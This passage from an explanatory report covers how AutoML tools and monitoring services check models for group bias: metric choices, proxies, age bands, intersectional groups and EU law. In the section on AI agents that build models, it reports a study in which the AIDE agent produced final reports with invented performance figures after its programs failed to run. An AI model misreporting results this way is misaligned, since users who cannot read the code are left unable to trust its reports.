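The suggested replacement for the bias check is code that customers write and run themselves. They look up the formula for each metric in Clarify's reference pages, calculate the metric with two general-purpose Python libraries (pandas and scikit-learn), and store the results in a separate tracking system. Amazon has published example projects to build on. The notice describes the metrics as "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency", and the arithmetic is simple because every metric in the hiring example needs only the counts in a confusion matrix and one division per group.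 For a non-expert, the programming is harder than the arithmetic. Clarify already required some technical skill, since many customers ran it from Python, but it provided ready-made functions for calculating the metrics.

The notice lists another Amazon product, Bedrock Evaluations, among the replacements, but it replaces only the part of Clarify that tested language models and other generative AI. AWS states that it does not replace bias detection for models that predict from tabular data, such as those AutoML users build to screen applicants or borrowers.

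On the same day, Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which monitored models after release and could raise an alarm when a fairness metric drifted from its starting value. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists seven ready-made monitoring projects as replacements. They focus on changes in the data, falling accuracy, the quality of generated text, or computing costs, and none lists bias as its focus. To monitor bias, the customer has to adapt a project to calculate selection rates and error rates separately for each group.

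The defaults in these projects also favour accuracy. One project sends an alert when accuracy falls below 0.80 and has similar preset limits for two other performance measures. Under the guidance, customers define their own fairness limits, such as the largest acceptable gap in selection rates. This is defensible because the right limit depends on the decision. But a customer who installs the project and changes nothing will get an alert if accuracy drops too far, and none if the gap between women and men widens.

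### How monitoring works after release

A model that passed a bias check before release can treat groups differently a year later, because the people it assesses change. For example, if a firm starts advertising jobs in a new region, one group's applicants may differ from those in the training data. A monitoring service stores the model's predictions and recalculates the fairness metric as new ones arrive.

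DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* explains that the user chooses protected attributes, a favourable outcome, a metric and a threshold. If the user made those choices before releasing the model, the software copies them over. It then tracks each group's score over time. By default, it gives an "At Risk" alert when one protected attribute scores below the threshold and a "Failing" alert when two do. If the user later changes these numbers, the software applies the new ones to the model's whole history, so a past period can change from "Failing" to acceptable even though the model's decisions were the same.

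The available metrics depend on whether the organisation reports true outcomes. Demographic parity needs only each person's group and the model's prediction, so a tool can calculate it as soon as the model has made its predictions. Equal opportunity also requires knowing whether the person was in fact suitable, which an employer learns after the person has worked there for months and a bank learns after the borrower has repaid or defaulted. To calculate error-based metrics, DataRobot therefore requires an association ID, a column that identifies each prediction, such as an application number. The organisation later uploads the true outcomes with the same IDs, and the software matches them to the predictions. Without the ID, a user can monitor selection rates but not true positive rates or precision.

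Feeding back outcomes solves only part of the problem when the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose the firm in the hiring example hires everyone the model selects, 500 people from group A and 380 from group B, and uploads a year later whether each person proved suitable. It can now calculate precision correctly, as 400/500 (80%) for group A and 240/380 (63%) for group B. But the true positive rate also depends on the suitable people the model rejected, 100 in group A and 60 in group B, and the firm has no outcomes for them because it never hired them. A calculation that uses only the uploaded rows gives 400/400 and 240/240, or 100% in both groups, and would do so even if the model had rejected most of the suitable people in group B.

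Some models do not have this gap. An employer that predicts which employees will resign eventually sees who leaves and who stays, whatever the model predicted. In hiring and lending, an organisation would need other evidence about the people it turned down, and a monitoring screen can show a perfect score even when that evidence is missing.

IBM's monitoring service calculates a fairness score every hour from the most recent predictions, according to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, and the user chooses how many predictions to include. If the model receives no new cases, the score stays the same, so a steady line on the chart may mean only that nobody has used the model.

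The service also changes the records and runs them through the model again, a method IBM calls perturbation. It copies every woman's record, changes only the sex to male and adds the copy to the men's records. It does the reverse with the men's records, so the two enlarged sets differ only in the column for sex. IBM calls the share of the enlarged men's set that receives the favourable outcome "perfect equality".

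To see what the method can detect, suppose the latest 200 applicants are 100 men and 100 women, and the model selects 50 of the men and 38 of the women. In one version of this example, the model uses sex as an input, and after the software switches the applicants' sex, the model selects 44 of the men and 44 of the women. In the other version, the model does not use sex, so the switch changes nothing.

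| | Model uses sex | Model does not use sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection rates, men and women | 50% and 38% | 50% and 38% |
| Men, plus women marked as men | (50 + 44) / 200 = 47% | (50 + 38) / 200 = 44% |
| Women, plus men marked as women | (38 + 44) / 200 = 41% | (38 + 50) / 200 = 44% |
| Ratio in the original records | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ratio after adding the switched records | 0.87 | 1.00 |

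Perturbation isolates the direct effect of the sex column, so it can distinguish a model that scores women lower because of their sex from one that selects fewer women for other reasons. But those reasons may include proxy variables, and a model that relies on proxies can score a perfect 1.00 on the enlarged sets while still selecting far fewer women. IBM's software also checks the original records, so it does not depend on perturbation alone. For attributes that the model does not use, IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations* describes a separate test for indirect bias, which searches the inputs for values associated with the attribute. For example, the occupation "student" may indicate a young applicant even if the model has no column for age.

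IBM's service needs true outcomes for the same reason as DataRobot's. IBM's *Evaluation metrics* includes statistical parity difference, which compares the groups' shares of favourable outcomes, and false positive rate difference, which requires knowing which cases should have been negative. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale* tells users to log the true outcomes regularly, either by uploading them by hand or by sending them through code. Either way, someone in the organisation has to keep collecting them while the model is in use.

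### Two audits of fairness features

The features described in a maker's documentation may differ from what a user finds on the screen. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bordeaux, examined this in two audits.

In *Democratise with Care*, Narayanan (2023) tried four point-and-click products: DataRobot, Dataiku, H2O Studio and RapidMiner Studio. The task was to predict which customers of a Portuguese bank would default on credit, using telephone marketing data that included their age and marital status. At each stage of the work, Narayanan looked for features that promote fairness, features that help users discover problems, and options for users to make changes. The audit left out the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft because people need to understand each platform before they can use its machine learning tool.

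Only Dataiku could evaluate a finished model with fairness metrics. It offered demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. None of the four products could build a model with fairness as a goal, and none prompted users to state the model's purpose. Only RapidMiner highlighted sensitive columns. All four documented how they had trained the model, but without mentioning fairness.

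The finding for DataRobot conflicts with the company's documentation, which describes several fairness metrics and two ways to reduce bias. That documentation is for version 11.0, a later release than Narayanan could have tested. Narayanan also does not specify which edition was audited, and it may have lacked the feature. Or Narayanan may have missed the feature because it is under the advanced options. The last explanation would be the most worrying for non-experts, who are less likely to look for such a feature than a researcher auditing the product for fairness.

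The second audit is part of Narayanan's 2025 thesis and covers eight tools: the same four products and four code libraries (AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and the H2O library). Each library had to have more than 3,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and at least 50 contributors. Narayanan opened new accounts, read the tutorials and documentation, worked through model-building tasks as a user would, and examined the wording of menus, warnings and reports. Narayanan marked each criterion as existing, partial or missing for each tool.

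The headline score is the share of criteria marked as existing. The published percentages correspond to 80 criteria per tool: 9 on terms of use and user training, 18 on the interface, 15 on how the product organises information, 20 on human control, and 18 on responsibility. The table shows each score, the number of criteria it represents, and the result of the first audit. The last column comes from a separate feature list in the thesis's appendix, which has a row for fairness metrics.

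| Tool | Fairness metrics found in 2023 | Criteria marked as existing, 2025 | Score, 2025 | Fairness metrics, 2025 appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | No | 68 of 80 | 85% | Full support |
| Dataiku | Yes | 56 of 80 | 70% | Full support |
| RapidMiner | No | 18 of 80 | 23% | Limited |
| H2O's studio | No | 15 of 80 | 19% | Limited |
| AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret, H2O library | Not tested | 4 of 80 each | 5% each | Limited |

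Many of the criteria behind these scores concern general qualities such as navigation, clear instructions and the ability to download a report, so DataRobot's 85% does not mean that it catches 85% of bias or has 85% of the possible fairness metrics. Partial features add nothing to a score, although 211 of the 640 marks across the eight tools were "partial", compared with 173 marked as existing. H2O's studio received its score for features alone because bugs prevented Narayanan from building a model with it.

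The thesis is also inconsistent. It reports that 36% of the features were missing, but 256 of 640 is 40%. The appendix also has 80 rows, but in it DataRobot gets full marks on 77 instead of 68, and FLAML on 11 instead of 4. Some of its rows cover support for graphics processors, encryption and version control, which have little to do with fairness. The main text says DataRobot fully prevents misuse, but the appendix describes its misuse prevention as "limited". The two leading products are far ahead in both versions, so these discrepancies do not change the order of the tools much, but they make small differences, such as 23% against 19%, meaningless.

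The libraries' score of 5% partly reflects their lack of screens, because 33 of the 80 criteria concern the interface and the organisation of information. For fairness metrics, the appendix rates all four libraries, RapidMiner and H2O's studio as "limited", which it defines as partial or community support. The scores therefore don't show whether PyCaret or the H2O library has a function for comparing groups. They are better evidence that a non-expert will get little help in finding and interpreting one.

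Users who can program can still use a separate fairness package such as Fairlearn, which Narayanan used to check both the products and the libraries. In that test on staffing data, AutoGluon often produced more balanced results than the products with far higher scores. Having many fairness features does not make a tool's models fairer unless somebody uses them.

### AI agents that build models on request

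Users can also get a model without programming by describing the task to an AI agent in ordinary language and supplying the data. The agent uses a large language model to write a program that trains a predictive model, then runs and revises the program over many rounds. Like an AutoML tool, it typically keeps the version that predicts best on held-out data. The agent may not have a fairness tab, so a comparison between groups may depend on the user requesting it or the agent doing it unprompted.

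*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) reports tests of two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, which uses AutoGluon. The task was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. The training data had over 17,000 images and a column for skin tone, and the separate test set had 656 images, balanced between light and dark skin. The researchers wrote four versions of the request, each more technically detailed than the last, and ran each agent seven times on every version. The table shows what the resulting programs did.

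| Request | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| The task only, in a dermatologist's words | Did not use the skin-tone column, measure fairness or try to improve it | Used skin tone as an ordinary input in about half the programs, with no step to improve fairness |
| Adds "Be fair towards skin tone" | The same | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted malignant and benign cases, regardless of skin tone |
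| Also names the metric to minimise | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | Much the same, but 2 of 7 reported performance for each group |
| Also suggests methods | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted the skin-tone groups |

AIDE never checked for bias when asked only for a model, and a plain request to be fair made no difference. It measured fairness reliably only when the request included the kind of detail a specialist would supply. MLZero responded to the plain request, but its reweighting addressed the balance between malignant and benign cases, not between light and dark skin.

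Even the programs intended to improve fairness did not succeed. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the agents' models often scored close to that for the darkest skin tones. Giving those patients more weight in training could not help much when the model had learned so little about their lesions. Every model the agents built scored at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists, and programs written by human specialists had better overall performance and smaller gaps between groups.

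AIDE also had a bug that prevented some of its programs from running, which the researchers had to fix before they could continue. In some of those runs, it still produced a final report with invented performance figures. A user who cannot read the code would have had no reason to doubt the report. A report could also falsely state that the model treats all groups equally, so the user needs to see the rates for each group and the predictions behind them.

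The study covers one medical image classification task, with 28 runs per agent, and uses OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1. Agents with newer models may do better, and most AutoML users work with tables rather than images. A second study covers tables, but it tested language models that write a program once, without running and revising it as agents do.

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write programs for seven prediction tasks, including creditworthiness, employee performance and the risk of reoffending. Each request listed the available columns and let the model choose among them. The researchers had added three irrelevant columns, such as a person's favourite colour. On average, the programs used a given sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, as an input in about 88% of cases, with rates ranging from 71%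 to 99% across models. The models did not simply use every column they received. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, included 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones.

Bui and colleagues treat the use of a sensitive attribute as a risk of discrimination, not proof of it. Leaving the column out would not make a model fair, since proxies can carry the same information. The column is also needed to compare the groups. The researchers read a sample of programs by hand and found that all of them used the sensitive attributes as standard inputs and none measured or corrected for bias.

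*FairAgent* (Dai and Zhang, 2025) presents an agent that looks for potential biases in a dataset, prepares the data and applies mitigation methods automatically. The agent is designed for people without deep technical expertise, but they still have to say what the model should achieve, because the agent selects mitigation methods according to their requirements.

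## Naming the groups and the favourable outcome

Before any of these tools can compare groups, someone has to choose the protected attribute, the groups and the favourable outcome. A mistake in these settings often produces no error message, and the software calculates a ratio for the wrong groups or the wrong outcome.

### Which columns the software recognises

When automatic detection is on, IBM's AutoAI looks for fourteen attributes in the training data: age, gender, ethnicity, color, religion, marital, disability, handicap, pregnancy, language, citizen_status, veteran_status, political_belief and genetic_information. Detection works only in English, so a German firm whose column "Geschlecht" contains "männlich" and "weiblich" should enter it by hand. IBM also warns that detection may miss an attribute with unusual values. Its documentation lists sex and postal code as attributes that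 AutoAI detects, although neither is among the fourteen.

IBM's sample code for a credit-risk model takes sex from a column called "personal_status", which combines sex with marital status in values such as "male single". The code manually assigns three male values to the reference group and one female value to the monitored group. A user who relied on automatic detection from a list of names might get a check on age but not on sex, and would have to read the list of detected attributes to notice.

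AutoAI also guesses which group is at risk, and for sex it monitors women. The guess could be wrong for a job such as nursing, where recruiters may have favoured women. With only two groups, a wrong guess does little harm, because AutoAI reports bias when the ratio is above 1.25 (1/0.8) as well as when it is below 0.8. If a model selects 50% of women and 38% of men, the ratio is 1.32 and AutoAI correctly reports bias.

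No list can tell a user which attributes matter for a particular decision. Dataiku's *Responsible AI training*, a tutorial for one of the products that Narayanan audited, suggests testing whether each candidate attribute is related to the recorded outcome. In its example, 50 women and 50 men apply for jobs and 50 people get one. If sex made no difference, about 25 women would be hired, but only 15 are. The chi-square test adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

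$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

All four cells of the table (women and men, hired and not hired) differ from the expected count of 25 by 10, so the result is 4 × 100/25 = 16. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. If 24 women had been hired, the result would be 0.16, which is no sign of a difference. The test uses past outcomes, so it can miss an attribute that is unrelated to them even if the new model makes more errors for some of the attribute's groups than for others. Weerts and colleagues note that it is often hard to anticipate which groups a model will fail.

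### How age bands change the result

DataRobot accepts only categorical attributes, meaning columns with a fixed set of values such as "female" and "male", so the user must first group ages in years into bands. AutoAI accepts numbers but still needs a range for each group. For example, IBM's credit sample compares people aged 25 and under with people aged 26 and over.

Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 applicants under 30, 50 of 100 in their thirties, 50 of 100 in their forties, and 32 of 100 aged 50 or over. The result of a fairness check depends on the age at which the user divides the applicants into groups.

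| Cut | Younger group selected | Older group selected | Ratio | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 132 of 300 (44%) | 0.88 | Passes |
| At 40 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 0.82 | Passes |
| At 50 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 0.64 | Fails |

The model is the same in every row. The first two cuts group applicants over 50 with younger people who do well, which hides the older applicants' low selection rate. A cut at 40 is a natural choice in the United States, where federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, but it would miss the problem here. Narrower bands would show it, but each band would contain fewer people, so its selection rate would be less reliable.

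Bands may also come with the data. In Dataiku's example, a phone company's table has a column of age groups, and nobody knows why the company chose them. In the tutorial, the user calculates each customer's age from their birth date and creates new bands, including one for customers over 55 because older people may be less likely to change provider. Starting from a suspicion about a particular group is better than accepting the existing bands, but a user who tries several sets of bands and reports only the one that passes can make almost any model look fair.

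### Groups that combine two attributes

A tool that checks sex and ethnicity separately can miss a problem that affects only women of one ethnicity. In the following example, 100 people of each kind apply:

| | Ethnicity X | Ethnicity Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Women selected | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Both | 110 of 200 (55%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | |

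The ratio is 47.5/55, or 0.86, for both sex and ethnicity, so the model passes both checks. But it selects only 35% of women of ethnicity Y, against 60% of men of the same ethnicity and 60% of women of ethnicity X, a ratio of 0.58. Both checks miss this disparity because each combines women of ethnicity Y with a group selected at 60%.

H2O's library can test such combinations. The user lists the protected columns and chooses a reference group, and the library compares every combination with that group. On a sample of US mortgage records from 2018, it compared 14 combinations of race and sex, with white men as the reference group. The favourable outcome was a prediction that the loan would not have an unusually high price. Based on the library's counts, women received that prediction 99% as often as men, so a check on sex alone would have found almost no difference. One racial group received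 it 84% as often as white applicants, and women in that group received it 81% as often as white men.

Combining attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, five ethnicities and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per combination. The smallest combinations in the mortgage data had 16 people.

If a tool handles only one attribute at a time, a user can still check combinations by adding a column with values such as "woman, ethnicity Y" before uploading the table, then naming that column as the protected attribute. The user has to think of this and prepare the data. Weerts and colleagues warn that when a tool does not handle combinations, users may be tempted to ignore them rather than do the work by hand.

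### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the bias

A user whose model fails a fairness check on sex may want to delete that column and retrain the model, on the theory that a model cannot discriminate by sex if it is trained on data that doesn't include sex.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 10 of the men and 50 of the women have taken a career break. A model with no column for sex rejects everyone who has taken a break and selects 60% of the rest. It selects 54 men and 30 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.56 times the men's. The career break is a proxy for sex. Deleting that column as well would help in this example, but in a real table, working hours and years of experience would probably carry some of the same information.

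H2O has run into this problem with its own product, Driverless AI. The company suggests dropping the columns that a check finds to be biased and rebuilding the model to get one free of bias. On data about 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, a first model predicted default for women 83% as often as for men. A later version left out sex, age, education, marital status and credit limit, but its results still differed by education and marital status. The remaining columns covered bills and repayments, which are not usually considered sensitive.

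Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to predict each customer's gender from the other columns in the same dataset. The best model had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Age and marital status were the most informative columns, but the credit limit and the latest bill also helped.

Their models for predicting default, meanwhile, looked fair on three standard metrics, with a disparate impact ratio as high as 0.99. The researchers conclude that such metrics fail to detect hidden discrimination. But their result shows only that some information about gender, though not a great deal, remains in the table after the gender column is deleted. The default models may not have used this information to women's disadvantage, and the nearly equal rates are some evidence that they did not.

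#### Finding proxies

Dataiku suggests three ways to look for proxies. The simplest is a correlation matrix, a grid that shows how closely each pair of columns moves together. It works only on numbers, so the user must first convert categories such as payment method. The user can also train a model to predict the protected attribute, as Navya and colleagues did, and see which columns help most. In the phone company's data, the best predictors of age group were the number of children in the household, occupation and marital status. Such a model can find columns that reveal the attribute only in combination, which a correlation matrix would miss. The third way is to ask people who know the field.

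H2O's library has a chart called an infogram, which gives each possible input two scores. Relevance measures how much the column helps to predict the outcome. The safety index is based on conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;\, X_j \mid S)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X_j$ is the column and $S$ is the set of protected attributes. The expression measures how much information the column adds about the outcome once race and sex are known. A column that predicts the outcome only because it reveals race therefore scores close to zero. Of seven columns in the mortgage data, the library accepted the loan amount, the property value and the loan-to-value ratio.

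A column rated "safe" can still be a proxy for race. Property values, for example, can differ between racial groups but also provide additional information about the loan, which gives the column a good score. The mortgage model described above used neither race nor sex as an input, yet its predictions differed considerably by race.

None of these methods can determine whether a proxy should be dropped. Occupation is correlated with age, but it may also be a good reason to expect a customer to leave. Dataiku advises users to train models with and without the suspect columns and compare the results, which is more informative than deleting every column that correlates with a protected attribute.

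#### When deletion makes things worse

Leaving out an attribute can also harm the group that the omission is supposed to protect. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female borrowers with a short credit history, and 10% of the men and 6% of the women default. A model that does not use sex as an input predicts a default rate of about 8% for all of them, so the women pay more interest than their actual risk justifies.

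Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found evidence of this at a large American online lender whose model used neither race nor gender. They compared each group's returns across 79,251 loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, returns should be similar across groups, so a higher return suggests that a group paid too much for its risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

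The lender lost a larger share of its money on loans to men and to Black borrowers, so its aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans does not explain the gaps. The researchers traced them to a model that overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Because the lender withheld its own risk scores, the researchers trained a similar model on the same inputs. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but American fair-lending law prohibits lenders from doing this. Data from one lender cannot establish how common the problem is, and the direction of the error differed between the two groups, so users cannot assume that deleting race and gender helps or hurts. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, also argues that responsibly collected data on protected attributes can reduce discrimination in lending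 models.

The column that defines the groups should stay available for the check, even if the user excludes it from training. Driverless AI can compare groups by a column that the user dropped before training. DataRobot lets users apply mitigation based on an attribute without making it an input to the model, and recommends this where the law forbids using the attribute to make predictions.

### When the data do not record the attribute

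Many organisations never ask about ethnicity, and American lenders are generally not allowed to. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied estimated it instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live to give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the person is Hispanic. The lender estimated gender from first names.

An analyst can use the probabilities as weights. If $p_i$ is the probability that applicant $i$ belongs to a group, and $d_i$ is 1 if the model selects that applicant and 0 if not, the group's estimated selection rate is:

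$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, d_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If three applicants have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and the model selects the first and last, the group's estimated selection rate is (0.9 + 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 67%. The alternative is to assign each person to their most likely group. Coots and colleagues tried both methods and reached similar conclusions.

Wrong guesses about group membership tend to make groups look more alike than they are. In the hiring example, the model selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. Suppose the software puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. Of the 1,000 people labelled A, 800 are then from group A and 200 from group B. The model selects 476 of them and 404 of the 1,000 people labelled B. The ratio rises to 0.85, so a model that should fail the 0.8 threshold passes.

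An organisation can also ask people directly. EU data protection law includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation in the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so only the ordinary rules apply to checks on them. An ethnicity guessed from a surname probably counts as special-category data too.

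Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained an exception for bias checks, but only for providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which covers both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system), whether or not the system is high-risk. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an overview from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A firm that builds a hiring model with an AutoML tool and uses it is probably both provider and deployer.

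The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect it.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
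- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Two of these conditions are hard to meet with AutoML products. Many run on the vendor's servers, so a user would need legal advice on whether uploading an ethnicity column gives another party access. Monitoring after release also requires each new applicant's group for as long as the model is in use, but the law requires deletion once the bias is corrected.

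Article 4a permits checks but does not require organisations to carry them out if they don't provide high-risk systems. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias in their data. For systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, that duty applies from 2 December 2027.

### Marking the wrong outcome as favourable

The remaining setting specifies which prediction people would want. In the hiring example, that is "select". If the user marks "reject" by mistake, the tool compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. The table shows how the mistake changes three metrics, with the smaller rate divided by the larger.

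| Metric | "Select" marked as favourable | "Reject" marked as favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 38/50 = 0.76, fails | 50/62 = 0.81, passes |
| Equal opportunity | 80/80 = 1.00, passes | 80/80 = 1.00, passes |
| Predictive parity | 63/80 = 0.79, fails | 80/90 = 0.89, passes |

Both failures become passes, although the model and the applicants are the same. AutoAI's upper limit of 1.25 would not catch the error either, because the ratio with group B as the monitored group would be 62/50 = 1.24.

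Naming the unfavourable outcome as the favourable one hides more of a disparity when the favourable outcome is rare. If a model selects 5% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.40, a clear failure. But the rejection rates are 95% and 98%, and their ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity.

The mistake is easy to make because the favourable outcome is not always the one the software treats as positive, as in DataRobot's loan example, or the one that sounds good. In Dataiku's example, a phone company predicts which customers will leave and offers them discounts. Leaving sounds bad, but customers benefit from being predicted to leave, so the favourable outcome is "Churned" (the value for customers who left). With that setting, the check shows that the model finds only 54% of the customers over 55 who leave, about 20 percentage points below the best-served age group,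 so older customers are missing out on discounts. If the user marked the opposite outcome, the same metric would measure how often the model recognises customers who stay, and this problem would not appear.

The right setting depends on what the organisation does with the prediction. If the phone company instead used the predictions to stop investing in customers who were about to leave, "Churned" would become the unfavourable outcome. A user can catch many reversals by checking the rates used to calculate the ratio. For example, if a firm hires 5% of applicants but the tool shows 95% receiving the favourable outcome, the setting is probably reversed.

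## Choosing the fairness metric

After naming the groups and the favourable outcome, the user needs a fairness metric. The hiring model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity and predictive parity, so the choice of metric determines whether a check on it reports bias. Makers of AutoML tools fix one metric for everyone, offer a short menu, provide a long list, or recommend a metric through a questionnaire.

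### Four ways to handle the choice

The disparate impact ratio is the only fairness metric in the interface of IBM's AutoAI. According to IBM, users who can program can go beyond it in a notebook. A fixed metric spares non-experts a decision they may not understand, and this one needs no recorded outcomes. But it can't reveal a difference in errors between groups. Suppose a model selected the usual 500 people from group A, 400 of them suitable, and then picked 500 members of group B at random, about 150 of them suitable. The ratio would be a perfect 1.00, although the model would find 80% of the suitable people in group A and only 50% in group B.

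ArcGIS lets the user choose a fairness metric from a menu. For predictions of a category, including yes or no, the options are demographic parity and equalized odds, each as a difference or a ratio. For predictions of a number, the only option compares the average error in each group. The menu doesn't include predictive parity, or equal opportunity as a separate metric. Esri gives little advice on choosing, though it says the equalized odds ratio may suit a model whose false positives have serious consequences. That metric is the smaller of two ratios, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates, so the user can't tell from a low score which kind of error caused it. The choice also affects which model the user gets, because the tool looks for an accurate model with a good enough score on the chosen metric.

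Amazon's Clarify has one of the longest lists of fairness metrics. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* states that there are eleven metrics for trained models, but its table contains thirteen. AWS tells customers that no model can satisfy all the metrics at once and advises them to consult "appropriate stakeholders" before deciding which ones matter.

Google Cloud's *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform* has a shorter list of five metrics and applies them all to one imaginary model, which decides on 200 college applicants from California and 100 from Florida. The table shows four of the metrics.

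| What the metric compares | California | Florida | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 70% | +0.15 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 35% | 50% | −0.15 |
| Share of qualified applicants accepted | 83% | 100% | −0.17 |
| Share of unqualified applicants rejected | 86% | 63% | +0.23 |

Under Google Cloud's general rule, a positive number may indicate bias in favour of the first group, here California. By that rule, two metrics favour California and two favour Florida. The rule can also mislead, because the difference in the last row is positive even though an unqualified applicant from Florida is more than twice as likely to get in as one from California.

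The fifth metric is the ratio of wrong rejections to wrong acceptances. In Google Cloud's result, wrong acceptances make up 20 of the 30 errors about Californians and all 30 of the errors about Floridians, so the model leans more towards wrong acceptances for Floridians. Google Cloud misreads this on its page and concludes that the model leans towards wrong acceptances for Californians. A non-expert who relied on that explanation would draw the wrong conclusion about both groups.

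DataRobot offers five options and a questionnaire for users who are unsure which to pick. They click "Help me choose" and answer a series of questions, each based on the previous answer, and the software recommends a metric. DataRobot warns that the questions can't capture every detail of a use case and that the recommendation is "not necessarily the correct (or only) metric". In September 2026 the company also offered the questionnaire for monitoring models after release.

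DataRobot's guide doesn't list the questions, but other descriptions suggest what the main branch is. According to TechTarget's *DataRobot releases new feature to detect AI bias*, a news report on the launch, one consideration is whether the predictions themselves should be balanced. DataRobot (2021), in a walkthrough of the feature, describes the decision as one between the share of each group that receives an outcome and the model's error rates. The company's reference page divides the metrics in the same way and explains when to use each kind, so the questionnaire probably follows this outline:

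| What should be equal | When it fits, according to DataRobot | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The organisation controls the outcome, or is willing to depart from the recorded outcomes | Share selected, number selected, or average score |
| Errors | The organisation does not control the outcome, or wants to match the recorded outcomes | True positive and true negative rates, or how often selections and rejections prove correct |

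It can be hard to tell whether an organisation controls the outcome. A firm that predicts whom it will hire controls that outcome completely, which points to demographic parity. If it predicts who will perform well, it has much less control, which points to error rates. The recommended metric could therefore differ for the same firm and applicants, depending on which column the firm predicts.

### One model, several verdicts

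The table shows several of these metrics for the hiring model. The limits for the first four come from Esri, and the last row uses the common threshold of 0.8.

| Metric | Score | Counts as fair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, difference | 0.00 | 0 to 0.25 | Passes |
| Equalized odds, ratio | 1.00 | 0.8 to 1 | Passes |
| Demographic parity, difference | 0.12 | 0 to 0.25 | Passes |
| Demographic parity, ratio | 0.76 | 0.8 to 1 | Fails |
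| Predictive parity, ratio | 0.79 | 0.8 to 1 | Fails |

AutoAI would report bias in this model, but ArcGIS would do so with only one of its four options, the demographic parity ratio. It would not report bias with the demographic parity difference, which compares the same selection rates of 50% and 38%, because Esri's limit for the difference is much looser than its limit for the ratio.

Real tools produce similar contradictions. Narayanan used several AutoML tools to build models from personnel data and compared the models' results for men and women. Two of the models show opposite patterns. The numbers are differences between the groups, so 0 means equality.

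| Model | Selection rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RapidMiner, predicting promotions | 0.005 | 0.157 | 0.200 |
| FLAML, predicting hiring | 0.159 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The promotion model picked about 29% of the women who deserved promotion and 13% of the men who did, yet a user who checked only demographic parity would approve it. Only 8.5% of employees in the data were promoted, so a model that rarely predicts promotion selects a tiny share of each group, and the two shares can't differ by much.

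The FLAML model made no errors on its test data, so it selected exactly the people whose recorded outcome was favourable. Its gap in selection rates therefore equals the gap in base rates. Narayanan rated this model fair, although its gap of 0.159 exceeds the thesis's 0.10 limit for a fair difference in selection rates. The dataset had only 215 rows, and Narayanan cautions that perfect results on it may mean the models had memorised the training data.

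### Why the metrics conflict

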